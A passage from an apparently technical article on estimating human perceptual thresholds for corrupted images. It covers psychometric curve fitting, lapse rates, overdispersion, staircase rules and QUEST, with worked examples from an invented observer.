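| Noise SD | none | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal strength $x$ | ∞ | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Correct out of 40 | 38 | 36 | 36 | 26 | 22 | 9 | 8 |
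| Observed accuracy | 95% | 90% | 90% | 65% | 55% | 23% | 20% |
| Fitted accuracy | 95% | 92% | 85% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 16% |

The last row comes from maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve under which the observed counts are most probable. If the true accuracy at strength $x_i$ is $p_i$ and the trials are independent, the probability of exactly $k_i$ correct answers in $n_i$ trials is binomial. Multiplying over the conditions gives the likelihood of the whole data set:

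$$L(m, s, l) = \prod_i \binom{n_i}{k_i}\, p_i^{\,k_i}\,(1-p_i)^{\,n_i-k_i}, \qquad p_i = g + (1-g-l)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_i - m}{s}\right)$$

At a noise SD of 0.32, for example, the observer was right 22 times out of 40. A curve that passes through 50% there gives this count a probability of 0.10. A curve that passes through 31% gives it a probability of 0.001, so it could only win if it did far better at the other strengths. A computer tries values of $m$, $s$ and $l$ until it can't increase the product any further. In practice it works with the logarithm,

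$$\log L = \text{constant} + \sum_i \left[\,k_i \log p_i + (n_i - k_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\right]$$

which has its maximum in the same place and avoids multiplying many tiny numbers. The guess rate $g$ stays at 1/16. Treutwein and Strasburger (1999), in *Fitting the psychometric function*, describe this as the usual choice in forced-choice tasks.

For these counts, the best-fitting curve has a midpoint of $m = 0.506$, a spread of 0.325 and a lapse rate of 0.051. The simulation used 0.50, 0.335 and 0.05. With the formula given earlier, the fitted curve gives a 50% threshold at a noise SD of 0.316, compared with a true value of 0.321. Single observed scores are off by up to eight percentage points, but the curve is fitted to all seven conditions, so their errors partly cancel.

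### How precisely the trials locate the threshold

The agreement above was partly luck. To see how far off a threshold could be, take the simplest case, in which the experimenter already knows the spread and lapse rate and runs all $n$ trials at one strength. The observed share of correct answers has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. The experimenter then slides the known curve sideways until it passes through the observed share. Where the curve has slope $p'$, a vertical error of one unit becomes a horizontal error of $1/p'$, so the standard error of the midpoint is roughly

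$$\mathrm{SE}(m) \approx \frac{1}{p'}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,I}}, \qquad I = \frac{(p')^2}{p(1-p)}$$

The information per trial, $I$, also follows from the likelihood. For one trial with outcome $y$ (1 if correct, 0 if not), the log-likelihood changes with $m$ at a rate of $-p'(y-p)/(p(1-p))$. Statisticians define information as the variance of this rate, which is $(p')^2/(p(1-p))$ because the variance of $y$ is $p(1-p)$. Information from separate trials adds up, even if the trials use different strengths.

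At the midpoint of the running example, the slope is

$$p' = (1-g-l)\,\frac{\varphi(0)}{s} = 0.8875 \times \frac{0.399}{0.335} = 1.06 \text{ per log10 unit}$$

With 40 trials, the observed accuracy has a standard deviation of 7.9 percentage points. Dividing 0.079 by 1.06 gives a standard error of 0.075 log10 units, or about 19% in noise SD. The next table repeats the calculation for the other strengths.

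| Noise SD | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 92% | 85% | 71% | 51% | 31% | 17% |
| Information per trial | 0.60 | 2.07 | 3.77 | 4.47 | 3.68 | 1.94 |
| SE of the midpoint from 40 trials | 0.205 | 0.110 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.082 | 0.113 |

A trial at the midpoint gives more information than seven trials at an SD of 0.08, where the observer is nearly always right. But missing the midpoint by a factor of 1.6 in either direction loses less than a fifth of the information, so a rough pilot is good enough.

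The formula also favours tasks with many alternatives. In a two-way task with the same $F$ and lapse rate, lucky guesses would raise the floor to 50% and flatten the curve, and the information at the midpoint would drop from 4.47 to 1.44. One 16-way trial would then be worth about three two-way trials. (In reality, $F$ would change with the task as well.)

All of the above assumes that the spread is known. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds*, a study of depth vision, warns that fixing the slope at a wrong value can bias the threshold, but estimating the slope takes many more trials. Suppose an experimenter runs every trial at a noise SD of 0.20, observes the true accuracy of 71%, and assumes a spread of 0.20 instead of 0.335. The estimated midpoint is then an SD of 0.26 instead of 0.32, and more trials at that strength will not correct the error. If the experimenter had tested at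 the true midpoint, the wrong spread would not have biased the estimate.

Spreading the trials over several strengths avoids this problem but makes the estimate of the midpoint moderately less precise. In the fit above, the standard error of the midpoint is 0.044, with the spread and lapse rate estimated from the same data. It would be 0.038 if the experimenter already knew both. Putting all 280 trials at the midpoint would reduce it to 0.028, but the experimenter could not estimate the slope from those trials.

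### What happens when the model allows no lapses

Many experimenters fix the lapse rate at zero, which assumes that people never make careless mistakes. Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*, show that one mistake can then badly distort the fit. Their hypothetical observer does a two-alternative task with 50 trials at each of six strengths. At the highest strength, the observer gets the first 49 trials right, then blinks, has to guess and guesses wrong. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, this error lowers the fitted slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If the lapse rate is free to vary, the slope hardly changes, at 1.062.

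This happens because of the term $\log(1-p_i)$. Where the curve predicts near-perfect accuracy, $1-p_i$ is almost zero, so an error there greatly lowers the log-likelihood. With the ceiling fixed at 100%, the fit can reduce this penalty only by flattening the whole curve. Errors near the threshold don't distort the fit this way, because the curve predicts frequent errors there.

With clean images, the problem is even worse. If the lapse rate is zero, the predicted accuracy on a clean photograph is exactly 100%, and the observer's two mistakes there are impossible. The likelihood is zero for every midpoint and spread. An experimenter who insists on a lapse rate of zero therefore has to throw the clean trials away, which gives the right-hand column here:

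| | True value | Lapse rate free | Lapse rate fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise SD at the midpoint | 0.316 | 0.312 | 0.286 |
| Spread | 0.335 | 0.325 | 0.376 |
| Noise SD at 50% correct | 0.321 | 0.316 | 0.307 |

The spread is 16% larger than in the free fit, and the noise at the midpoint is 8% lower. The 50% threshold moves by only 3%, because there are data on both sides of it and any reasonable curve has to cross 50% at about the same place. So this bias matters less to a designer who wants only that threshold than to one who uses the slope to place further levels.

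Wichmann and Hill measured the bias in 672,000 simulated experiments, with seven ways of placing the stimulus strengths, lapse rates from 0 to 5%, and between 120 and 960 trials. With the lapse rate fixed at zero, the estimated slope was up to 30% too shallow. More trials shrank the error bars without reducing the bias, so at 960 trials the true value was frequently outside the 95% interval. Fixing the lapse rate at a small value such as 2% worked only if the true rate was within about a percentage point of that value.

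They recommend estimating the lapse rate together with the other parameters, but only within the range from 0 to 0.06, because they think an observer who lapses more often needs encouragement or replacement. This limit is reasonable for trained observers detecting faint patterns, but it can be too low for photographs. The observers of Geirhos and colleagues got at least 6% wrong even on full-contrast images without noise, partly because they mistook cats for dogs, and encouragement would not prevent such mistakes. With a cap of 0.06, the fit would again have to flatten the curve to account for these errors. When Schütt and colleagues refitted 489 real data sets with new software, 45 had lapse rates well above the old program's limit of 5%, and the curves the old program had fitted to them were too shallow.

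Prins (2012), in *The psychometric function: The lapse rate revisited*, raised a more general objection to the recommendation. He repeated the simulations and confirmed that fixing the lapse rate at zero causes bias. But he could not reproduce the finding that freeing it removes the bias, and still found systematic errors in both thresholds and slopes. According to the documentation of the Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, data with few or no trials near the ceiling contain almost no information about the lapse rate, so a free lapse rate can take a misleading value and distort the other estimates.

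A corruption experiment can avoid much of this because the clean photograph is at the ceiling by construction. In the running example, the 40 clean trials don't measure the midpoint directly, but without them its standard error would rise from 0.044 to 0.064, and that of the lapse rate from 0.03 to 0.07. Using those 40 trials at the six noise strengths instead would bring the midpoint's error down only to 0.059. Clean trials are therefore worth including even when only the threshold matters. This assumes that the lapse rate is the same at all strengths.

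### Error bars, and data that vary too much

The standard errors so far come from a large-sample approximation, which gives a noise SD of about 0.26 to 0.38 at the midpoint for the running example. A common alternative for small data sets is the bootstrap, which Wichmann and Hill cover in a companion paper. It involves simulating several thousand experiments of 280 trials from the fitted curve, fitting each one, and taking the range that contains the middle 95% of the thresholds. According to Schütt and colleagues, several earlier studies found that bootstrap intervals for psychometric functions can be too narrow.

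The software psignifit 4 uses Bayesian inference. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each combination of parameters is before the experiment, and multiplies it by the likelihood at every point on a grid of parameter values. After rescaling, the products show how plausible each combination is given the data. The resulting 95% credible interval for the threshold also accounts for uncertainty in the spread and lapse rate.

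The default priors in psignifit 4 need some attention in a corruption experiment. The threshold prior is flat across the tested range and falls to zero over a distance of half the range beyond it. If a mild corruption never lowers performance to 50%, the program will still report a threshold not far above the strongest setting, but that estimate will depend largely on the prior. The default prior for the lapse rate has a mean of 9%, which suits photographs better than a hard limit of 6%.

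A more serious problem is that real responses often vary more than the binomial formula allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. People get tired, lose concentration or improve with practice, so that 40 trials at one strength don't all have the same chance of success. Schütt and colleagues handle this with a beta-binomial model. For each block of $N$ trials at one strength, the model first draws a success probability at random from a beta distribution, whose mean is the value $p$ on the curve and whose variance is $\eta^2 p(1-p)$. It then draws the answers using that probability. The observed share of correct answers has the variance

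$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\left[1 + (N-1)\,\eta^2\right]$$

With $\eta = 0$, this is the binomial variance. With $\eta = 0.2$ and blocks of 40, the bracket equals 2.56, so all standard errors grow by a factor of 1.6, and the midpoint's standard error rises from 0.044 to 0.071. Adding trials to the same blocks helps only up to a point, because at 50% accuracy the standard deviation of a block's score can't fall below 10 percentage points, however many trials the block contains.

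In simulations with $\eta = 0.2$, the 95% credible intervals contained the true value 92 to 97% of the time. With $\eta = 0.5$, this dropped to around 80% for thresholds, but such extreme variation may be rare. None of the 489 real data sets had an $\eta$ above 0.35, and few came near 0.2. However, those data came from simple contrast tasks, mostly in long experiments. Online workers naming noisy photographs may respond less consistently.

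Estimating $\eta$ takes at least about ten blocks, so the seven conditions of the running example are too few. Schütt and colleagues advise pooling trials at the same strength within a session, so splitting the experiment into two sessions of 140 trials would give 14 blocks. They also warn against pooling natural images if some make the task much harder than others. Randomly assigning photographs to strengths reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

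### Checking the fit

A threshold from a badly fitting curve isn't worth much, however narrow its interval. Wichmann and Hill measure the misfit by the deviance, which is twice the difference between the log-likelihood of a model that reproduces every observed score exactly and that of the fitted curve:

$$D = 2\sum_i \left[k_i \log\frac{k_i}{n_i p_i} + (n_i-k_i)\log\frac{n_i-k_i}{n_i(1-p_i)}\right]$$

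For the invented counts, $D$ is 3.6. With seven conditions and three fitted parameters, a correct model should give about 4, so the scatter is unremarkable. That comparison relies on the chi-squared distribution, which can be badly wrong when blocks are small. In one of Wichmann and Hill's examples, with two trials per block, a chi-squared test would have rejected 90% of the valid data sets. They advise instead simulating many data sets from the fitted curve and checking how often their deviance exceeds the observed one. A very low deviance is also suspicious, since it may mean that someone removed outliers without reporting it.

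A fitted curve can have the wrong shape even when its deviance is normal. In Wichmann and Hill's example, a visual masking experiment with ten stimulus strengths and 50 trials at each, the deviance was an ordinary 8.3. But the deviations from the curve tended to be positive where predicted accuracy was low and negative where it was high. The correlation of −0.61 was too strong to attribute to chance, so they rejected the Weibull function for these data. Plotting the same deviations in the order of testing can reveal learning, which puts early scores below the curve and late ones above it.

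### A precedent with ImageNet photographs

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) ran the closest existing experiment to the one described here, though for a different purpose. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, they tested which level of detail people and neural networks use to recognise objects. They added noise to one band of spatial frequency at a time, from coarse blotches (centred on 1.75 cycles per image) to fine grain (112 cycles per image). If noise in a band ruins recognition, the observer must have been relying on detail of that size.

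Fourteen people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk named the object in each image from 16 categories, with no time limit. The images were greyscale versions of ImageNet photographs, with contrast reduced to 20% to limit clipping. The noise had seven frequency bands, each an octave wide (a doubling of frequency), and five standard deviations (SDs): 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.16. Each person did 1,100 trials, including 50 for practice, with about 31 images for each combination of band and SD. The session took about an hour and paid 20 dollars.

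Subramanian and colleagues averaged accuracy across observers, on the grounds that individuals differed little, and defined the threshold for each band as the noise SD at which this average fell below 50%. They did not interpolate or fit a psychometric function, so each threshold could only be one of the tested values, or "above 0.16" if accuracy never fell that far. A threshold of 0.08 therefore means that accuracy crossed 50% somewhere between 0.04 and 0.08, a range of 0.3 log10 units. That range is four times the standard error from 40 well-placed trials in the running example, although this experiment collected over 400 responses for each combination. Those responses carry less information than 400 independent trials if everyone saw the same 31 images. Interpolating between the tested strengths or fitting a curve could have located the thresholds much more finely without more trials.

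The coarse steps also affect the paper's main result. The paper describes which frequencies people use by fitting a bell curve to the seven thresholds, numbered from 0 for "above 0.16" to 4 for 0.02. The published parameters for the average observer imply a threshold of 0.08 in two neighbouring bands and "above 0.16" in the other five. So only two bands gave a threshold within the tested range, and two equal points don't determine the width of a bell curve very well. The paper reports a width of 1.0 octave, but 0.8 fits these points equally well and 1.3 almost as well. Fits to the individual observers averaged 1.4 octaves. The broader conclusion, that the 76 tested networks respond to a wider range of frequencies than people do, looks safer because the networks' widths ran from 2.3 to 6 octaves.

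Twelve of the 88 available networks scored below 50% on the low-contrast images even without noise, so they had no 50% threshold and the researchers excluded them. In an appendix, the researchers suggest measuring accuracy relative to each network's score without noise, which would have kept these networks in.

A benchmark designer can't reuse these thresholds, because they apply to noise in a single band and to photographs with reduced contrast. The noise strengths of Geirhos and colleagues also apply to reduced-contrast photographs. The experiment does show that people recruited online can do the 16-way task with noisy ImageNet photographs for an hour and still score well above 80% on the images without noise. Subramanian and colleagues have also published their data, so anyone could fit psychometric functions to the existing responses, at least for the two bands where accuracy crosses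 50%.

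## Staircase procedures

When corruption strengths are fixed in advance, many trials fall too far from the threshold to reveal much about it. A staircase procedure avoids most of these trials by setting the strength for each trial based on the previous answer.

### One step harder, one step easier

The simplest version is the up-down rule. After a correct answer, the computer makes the corruption one step stronger, and after an error it makes it one step weaker. On a log scale, each step multiplies or divides the noise SD by the same factor. (The name comes from experiments with faint signals, where "up" means a stronger signal and so an easier trial. "Harder" and "easier" are less confusing for corruptions.)

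If the observer's accuracy at the current noise strength is $p$, the next trial is harder with probability $p$ and easier with probability $1-p$. The noise strength therefore tends to increase when $p$ is above 0.5 and decrease when it is below, so the run drifts towards the strength at which $p = 0.5$ and then fluctuates around it.

Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, points out that staircase procedures require few assumptions. Accuracy has to fall steadily as the trials get harder, at least over the tested range, but the experimenter doesn't need a formula for the curve relating accuracy to difficulty. If the observer tires and the threshold moves, the staircase follows it.

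Settling at 50% correct is sensible in the 16-way task because that level is almost exactly halfway between the guess rate and a perfect score. In a two-way task, however, 50% is the guess rate. An observer who can see anything at all is right more than half the time, so the noise increases until the picture is no longer visible, and then varies at random. Lilljebjörn and colleagues criticise an earlier study of acceleration in cars for using the simple rule in a two-way task, which means its thresholds may not mark differences that drivers could reliably feel.

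### A run of 15 trials

Here is an invented run for the observer from the running example, whose true 50% threshold is a noise SD of 0.32. The step is 0.2 on the log10 scale, which gives the same strengths as before. The experimenter starts with mild noise so the observer understands the task, and stops at the sixth reversal (a trial at which the staircase changes direction).

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
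|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise SD | .08 | .13 | .20 | .32 | .50 | .32 | .20 | .32 | .50 | .32 | .50 | .79 | .50 | .32 | .20 |
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Reversal | | | | | R | | R | | R | R | | R | | | R |

The traditional estimate is the average signal strength at the reversals. Here the reversals are at 0.3, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7, and their mean of 0.433 corresponds to a noise SD of 0.37. It is better to average an even number of reversals, so that the strong-noise and weak-noise turning points count equally.

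The alternative is to fit a psychometric function to all 15 answers by maximum likelihood, as with constant stimuli. Fifteen trials are too few to determine three parameters, so the fit treats the spread and lapse rate as known. It gives a 50% threshold of 0.40 with a standard error of 0.135 log10 units, so anything from about 0.21 to 0.73 is compatible with the data. The reversal average happened to be closer to the true threshold, but the uncertainty is too large for this to show which method is better.

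Fitting does have practical advantages. It uses every answer, gives an error bar, and lets the experimenter read off thresholds for criteria other than the one the staircase aimed at. Lilljebjörn and colleagues ran a staircase aimed at 67% correct and took their thresholds from fitted curves. But a staircase avoids strengths far from its target, so the fitted curve may be accurate near the target and poor elsewhere, as Leek, Hanna and Marshall (1992) warn in *Estimation of psychometric functions from adaptive tracking procedures*. In *Sampling Plans for Fitting the Psychometric Function*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana found in simulations that plans built from fixed-step staircases could recover the whole curve almost optimally, provided the fitted formula had the right shape. With the wrong shape, every parameter except the threshold came out wrong, which matters to a designer who also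 wants the slope.

### Rules for targets other than 50%

To aim at a higher accuracy, the experimenter can demand several correct answers in a row before making the task harder, while still making it easier after any single error. Levitt calls these transformed up-down rules. Suppose the rule demands $n$ correct answers. At a strength where accuracy is $p$, the observer completes the sequence without an error with probability $p^n$, so the next move is harder with probability $p^n$ and easier with probability $1-p^n$. The two balance when

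$$p^n = 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.5^{1/n}$$

A mirror-image rule, which makes the task easier only after two errors in a row, balances when $(1-p)^2 = 0.5$, or 29.3% correct.

| Rule | Target accuracy | Noise SD for the invented observer |
|---|---|---|
| Easier after 2 errors, harder after 1 correct | 29.3% | 0.52 |
| Easier after 1 error, harder after 1 correct | 50% | 0.32 |
| Easier after 1 error, harder after 2 correct | 70.7% | 0.20 |
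| Easier after 1 error, harder after 3 correct | 79.4% | 0.15 |
| Easier after 1 error, harder after 4 correct | 84.1% | 0.13 |

The targets are raw percentages, so they can be higher than the observers' accuracy ceiling. That ceiling was 80.5% for the observers in Geirhos and colleagues' study, so a rule aimed at 84.1% would keep making the images cleaner without reaching its target.

The transformed rules can't aim at 75%, the halfway point in a two-way task without lapses. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, found a simpler way to reach it, or any other target. His weighted rule responds to every answer, as the simple rule does, but uses different step sizes for the two directions. The run is in balance when the average move is zero:

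$$p \times \text{step harder} = (1-p) \times \text{step easier}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\text{step easier}}{\text{step harder}} = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

For a 75% target, the ratio is $0.75/0.25 = 3$, so the noise goes up one step after a correct answer and down three after an error. The formula printed in the 1991 paper swaps the two step sizes, as Kaernbach later pointed out on a mailing list. A staircase programmed from the printed formula would target 25% instead.

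The weighted rule suits a criterion stated as a fraction of the distance from floor to ceiling performance. For the observers in Geirhos and colleagues' study, the halfway point was 43.4% correct, which requires steps toward easier images to be 0.77 times the size of steps toward harder ones. No transformed rule in Levitt's table targets 43.4%.

Kaernbach also argues that the weighted rule wastes less information. Under the three-correct rule, the level changes by the same amount whether an observer gets two right and then one wrong or gets the first one wrong. The weighted rule counts the two correct answers. In his simulation of a two-way task, with 10,000 runs per condition, the weighted rule aimed at 75% correct had about 5% less error than the two-correct rule, or needed about 10% fewer trials for the same precision. The gain is small and he had not yet checked it with people, so the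 freedom to choose the target is the better reason to use the weighted rule.

For corruptions with coarse settings, such as JPEG compression, steps in a 3:1 ratio may be impractical. An older method that Kaernbach discusses would avoid this problem by using equal steps. It makes the task easier after every error, but harder after a correct answer only with probability 1/3. The steps balance when $p/3 = 1-p$, which again gives 75%. The extra randomness should reduce precision somewhat.

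### How large the steps should be

Large steps bring a run to the threshold quickly but then overshoot it in both directions, while small steps may take most of the experiment to reach the threshold but then stay close to it. Treutwein (1995), in *Adaptive Psychophysical Procedures*, cites an old result that the best fixed step for the simple rule is between 0.5 and 2.4 times the spread, or 0.17 to 0.80 log10 units for the invented observer. Kaernbach's simulations favoured a much smaller step, roughly a quarter of the spread, but he studied different rules in a two-way task, and his larger steps did well in short runs but badly in long ones.

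The obvious compromise is to start with large steps and shrink them. In 1951, the statisticians Robbins and Monro proved that a run will converge on any target accuracy $p^*$ if the steps shrink in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the trial number. With $Z_n = 1$ for a correct answer and 0 for an error, the next signal strength is

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - \frac{c}{n}\,(Z_n - p^*)$$

On trial $n$, a correct answer lowers the signal by $c(1-p^*)/n$ and an error raises it by $cp^*/n$, so the ratio of the two steps is the same as in the weighted rule. The best constant $c$ is 1 divided by the slope of the psychometric function at the target. For the invented observer with a 50% target, the slope is 1.06, so the first step is 0.47 log10 units, a factor of three in noise, and the tenth is 0.047 log10 units.

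The experimenter usually doesn't know the slope and has to guess it. According to Levitt, a first step twice the best size lowers efficiency by 25%, while a first step half the best size lowers it by nearly 100%, because the steps can shrink to almost nothing before the run reaches the threshold. When in doubt, it is safer to start with a step that is too large than one that is too small.

An early mistake causes the same problem. Suppose the invented observer starts at a noise SD of 0.08 with the best step size and clicks the wrong category on the first trial. The noise drops to 0.027. Because later steps are smaller, the observer then needs 14 correct answers in a row to bring the noise back up to the threshold. In 1958, Kesten proposed an accelerated version that, after the first two trials, shrinks the step only when the answers switch between right and wrong. The step size then stays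 the same during a run of correct answers, and the observer needs only seven to return to the threshold.

*Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation* tested the accelerated version in simulations. With an easy starting point and a large first step, it converged accurately regardless of the curve's spread and outperformed fixed-step staircases. It also worked for targets far from the middle of the curve. These properties make it attractive for corruptions whose slope nobody has measured.

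PEST (Parameter Estimation by Sequential Testing), which Taylor and Creelman published in 1967, stays at one strength until the number of correct answers is clearly too high or too low for the target. With a 75% target and the tolerance its inventors suggested, five correct answers in a row make the task harder and two errors in a row make it easier. The step halves at each reversal and can double again if the strength keeps moving in one direction. PEST stops when the step falls below a preset size and takes the last strength as the threshold. Enlarging the step helps after a bad start or a drift in the observer's performance. However, the rules for changing the step are heuristic, and Levitt found them hard to compare with methods whose behaviour follows from theory.

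### Biased starts, short runs and missed targets

Suppose the observer in the 15-trial run had made a mistake on trial 2, at a noise SD of 0.13, and otherwise answered as before. The staircase would have gone back to 0.08 and then climbed again. This would have added two reversals at very mild noise, and the sixth reversal would have come on trial 12. The estimate, which is the average noise SD at the six reversals, would have been 0.23 instead of 0.37, more than a third lower.

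Either of two precautions would have prevented most of the error. Kaernbach discards the first two reversals of each run, which here gives an estimate of 0.35 from the remaining four. Fitting a curve with a lapse rate of 5% to the same 12 trials gives 0.36, because the formula allows for an occasional wrong answer at mild noise.

Even without a slip, the starting strength affects the estimate from a short run. Lilljebjörn and colleagues cite 1998 simulations by García-Pérez in which it strongly biased estimates from fewer than 20 reversals. Levitt advised continuing for "at least six or eight" reversals, which now looks too few unless the experimenter starts near the threshold or combines many runs.

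*A comparison of fixed-step-size and Bayesian staircases for sensory threshold estimation* recommends 18 to 30 reversals of the three-correct rule, or roughly 80 to 130 trials for the invented observer with steps of 0.1. This recommendation came after results from real observers didn't match the paper's simulations. In the simulations, estimates became more precise with more trials, and Bayesian procedures, which choose each strength from a running calculation of where the threshold probably lies, were more efficient than staircases. With real observers, the estimates didn't settle on a value, their scatter didn't shrink as expected, and the two methods were about equally efficient. The error bars in this section are probably too small, because they all come from an invented observer who never changes.

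García-Pérez's 1998 paper also describes a bias that remains however long the run is. At the strength where $p^n = 0.5$, harder and easier moves are equally likely. But the staircase also visits strengths on either side, and if it returns more slowly from one side, the average reversal shifts that way. In a two-way task, an observer who sees nothing still guesses right twice in a row a quarter of the time, which sends the staircase further into heavy noise. This hardly ever happens in the 16-way task, where lapses matter more because they interrupt strings of correct answers at mild noise. The next table gives the accuracy at the average reversal in a very long run with equal steps. The two-way observer differs only in having a guess rate of 50%.

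| Task and rule | Intended accuracy | With steps of 0.1 | With steps of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way, 2 correct in a row | 70.7% | 69.8% | 66.4% |
| 16-way, 3 correct in a row | 79.4% | 80.0% | 81.8% |

With the large steps, the estimated two-way threshold is a noise SD about a fifth too high. The simple rule in the 16-way task has almost no bias, because the curve is nearly symmetrical around 50%. With steps of 0.2, its average reversal is at 0.32, which is the correct value. The bias can therefore be ignored in a benchmark that uses 16 categories and a 50% criterion. For other rules, small steps or a fitted curve will remove most of it.

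### Observers who notice the rule

After a few trials of a staircase, an attentive participant realises that mistakes make the next picture clearer. In a yes/no task, the participant can use this to anticipate the next picture and adjust their answers. In the 16-way task, knowing that the next picture will be noisier doesn't reveal whether it shows a dog or a chair, but an online worker who is tired of difficult pictures could deliberately give a few wrong answers to get easier ones.

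The standard remedy is to run two or more staircases at once and pick at random which one supplies the next trial. Corruption experiments lend themselves to this, since the designer needs thresholds for many corruption types anyway. If noise, blur and fog alternate unpredictably, the observer can't easily connect a mistake with a later improvement. (Each trial also needs a new photograph, which hides the pattern further but adds variation of its own.)

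Interleaved staircases can also measure the slope. Levitt recommends pairing the 70.7% and 29.3% rules, which target points on either side of the midpoint. For a curve that runs from 0 to 100%, the distance between these points is 1.09 times the spread. Guesses and lapses flatten the invented observer's curve, which increases the distance to 1.25 times the spread, so applying Levitt's factor unchanged would overestimate the spread by 14%. In a sound-localization experiment with five listeners, Levitt compared this pair with one aimed at 84.1% and 15.9%. The wider pair needed more trials per run, but its error variance per 100 trials was about 30% lower.

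A third use is to check whether each answer depends on the previous one. The experimenter runs two identical staircases, one on trials that follow a correct answer and the other on trials that follow an error. If the two thresholds differ by more than chance would explain, the trials are not independent, and error bars that assume independence are wrong.

### A staircase that hardly ever turned round

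A plot of a staircase that levels off doesn't prove that the run has found a threshold. *Dynamic Computerized Tumbling-E Testing for Temporal Reliability of Human Sequential Perceptual Decisions* (Sandhu and Hu, 2026) reports 1,154 trials from 77 sessions of a computerised eye test. A letter E appeared in one of four orientations, the participant indicated which way it pointed, and the program adjusted the size of the next letter. The average letter height fell from 29.4 minutes of arc on the first trial to 5.0 on the twentieth, about the size of the letters on the 20/20 line of an eye chart. Sandhu and Hu describe this as convergence near that size and as adaptation towards threshold.

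Their own counts make that hard to accept. Of 1,077 moves from one trial to the next, 89.2% made the letter smaller, 10.2% left it unchanged and 0.6% (about six moves) made it larger, so at least 70 of the 77 sessions never went back to a larger letter. Once an equal-step staircase has reached its target, moves in the two directions should be about equally common. A weighted rule allows an imbalance, but a ratio of 150 to 1 would imply a target of 99.3% correct, which is too high to be called a threshold.

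Probably either participants kept answering correctly down to the smallest letters, in which case their thresholds lie below the tested sizes, or the program did not enlarge the letter after an error. The 76 timeouts suggest the second explanation, since only about six of them can have led to a larger letter. If the program left the size unchanged after a failure, the letters could only get smaller, and the final size would depend partly on the number of trials.

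The average size does level off over the last three trials, but a limit in the software or the screen would look the same. The smallest letters were 7 pixels high, and an E needs at least five rows of pixels for its three bars and two gaps. The recorded answers can't show whether the levelling off reflects a threshold or such a limit, because Sandhu and Hu found that the column marking them as correct or incorrect was uninformative. That also rules out fitting a curve afterwards. Sandhu and Hu were mainly interested in response times and say that the test doesn't measure clinical acuity, but the data don't show that it reached any threshold.

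Lilljebjörn and colleagues had a milder version of the problem and recognised it. One driver was still mostly right at a 4% difference in acceleration, the smallest the experiment allowed, so the staircase could not oscillate around its target. They fitted curves instead of averaging reversals, and they concede that 20 trials per condition were too few. A corruption staircase can get stuck in the same way at the strongest setting the software allows. Averaging the reversals would then give a value close to that limit, whatever the observer's true threshold.

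## QUEST and later Bayesian procedures

QUEST, which Watson and Pelli published in 1983, uses all previous answers to set the next corruption strength, whereas a staircase uses only the last few. QUEST assigns a probability to each possible threshold in a list, updates the probabilities after every answer, and runs the next trial at the most probable threshold.

### The algorithm

King-Smith, Grigsby and colleagues (1994), in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method*, list three assumptions behind QUEST. The psychometric function has the same shape under all conditions and only slides along the log axis, the observer's threshold stays the same throughout the run, and each answer is independent of the others. Given these, the procedure is as follows:

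1. Before the first trial, give every possible log threshold $T$ a probability. This is the prior. Watson and Pelli used a Gaussian with a centre and width taken from the experimenter's experience.
2. Run a trial at the most probable threshold.
3. Multiply the probability of each threshold by the chance that an observer with that threshold would have given the answer just received.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop after a fixed number of trials or when the remaining range of thresholds is narrow enough.
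5. Divide the final distribution by the prior and take its peak as the estimate. The prior then affects where the trials go but not the result.

If $q_n(T)$ is the distribution after trial $n$, $x_n$ the signal strength and $r_n$ the answer, the third step is Bayes' theorem:

$$q_n(T) \propto P(r_n \mid x_n, T)\; q_{n-1}(T)$$

Watson and Pelli modeled $P$ with a Weibull curve. On a log10 axis, its rising part is $F = 1 - \exp(-10^{\beta(x-T)})$, with the slope $\beta$ fixed at 3.5.

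Here are three updates for the invented observer, whose true midpoint is a noise SD of 0.32. The updates use that observer's own curve instead of the Weibull, and only five possible midpoints, to keep the arithmetic comparable with earlier sections. The experimenter's prior favours a midpoint of 0.20.

| Possible midpoint (noise SD) | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 10% |
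| Chance of a correct answer at SD 0.20 | 31% | 51% | 71% | 85% | 92% |
| After trial 1 (SD 0.20, correct) | 10% | 25% | 29% | 21% | 15% |
| Chance of an error at SD 0.32 | 83% | 69% | 49% | 29% | 15% |
| After trial 2 (SD 0.32, wrong) | 17% | 36% | 30% | 13% | 5% |
| After trial 3 (SD 0.20, correct) | 9% | 30% | 35% | 18% | 7% |

In the middle column, the prior of 25% times the 71% chance of a correct answer is 17.6%. The five products add up to 60.8%, and 17.6 divided by 60.8 gives the new probability of 29%. This is now the highest of the five probabilities, so trial 2 uses an SD of 0.32. The wrong answer on that trial moves the peak back to 0.20, and the third answer moves it to 0.32 again.

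The peak is at the true value after three trials only by luck. On the log10 scale, the standard deviation of the distribution has only fallen from 0.25 to 0.21, so the estimate could still easily be off by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. A real program would use a much finer grid. King-Smith and colleagues used steps of 0.05 log units over a range of 5.

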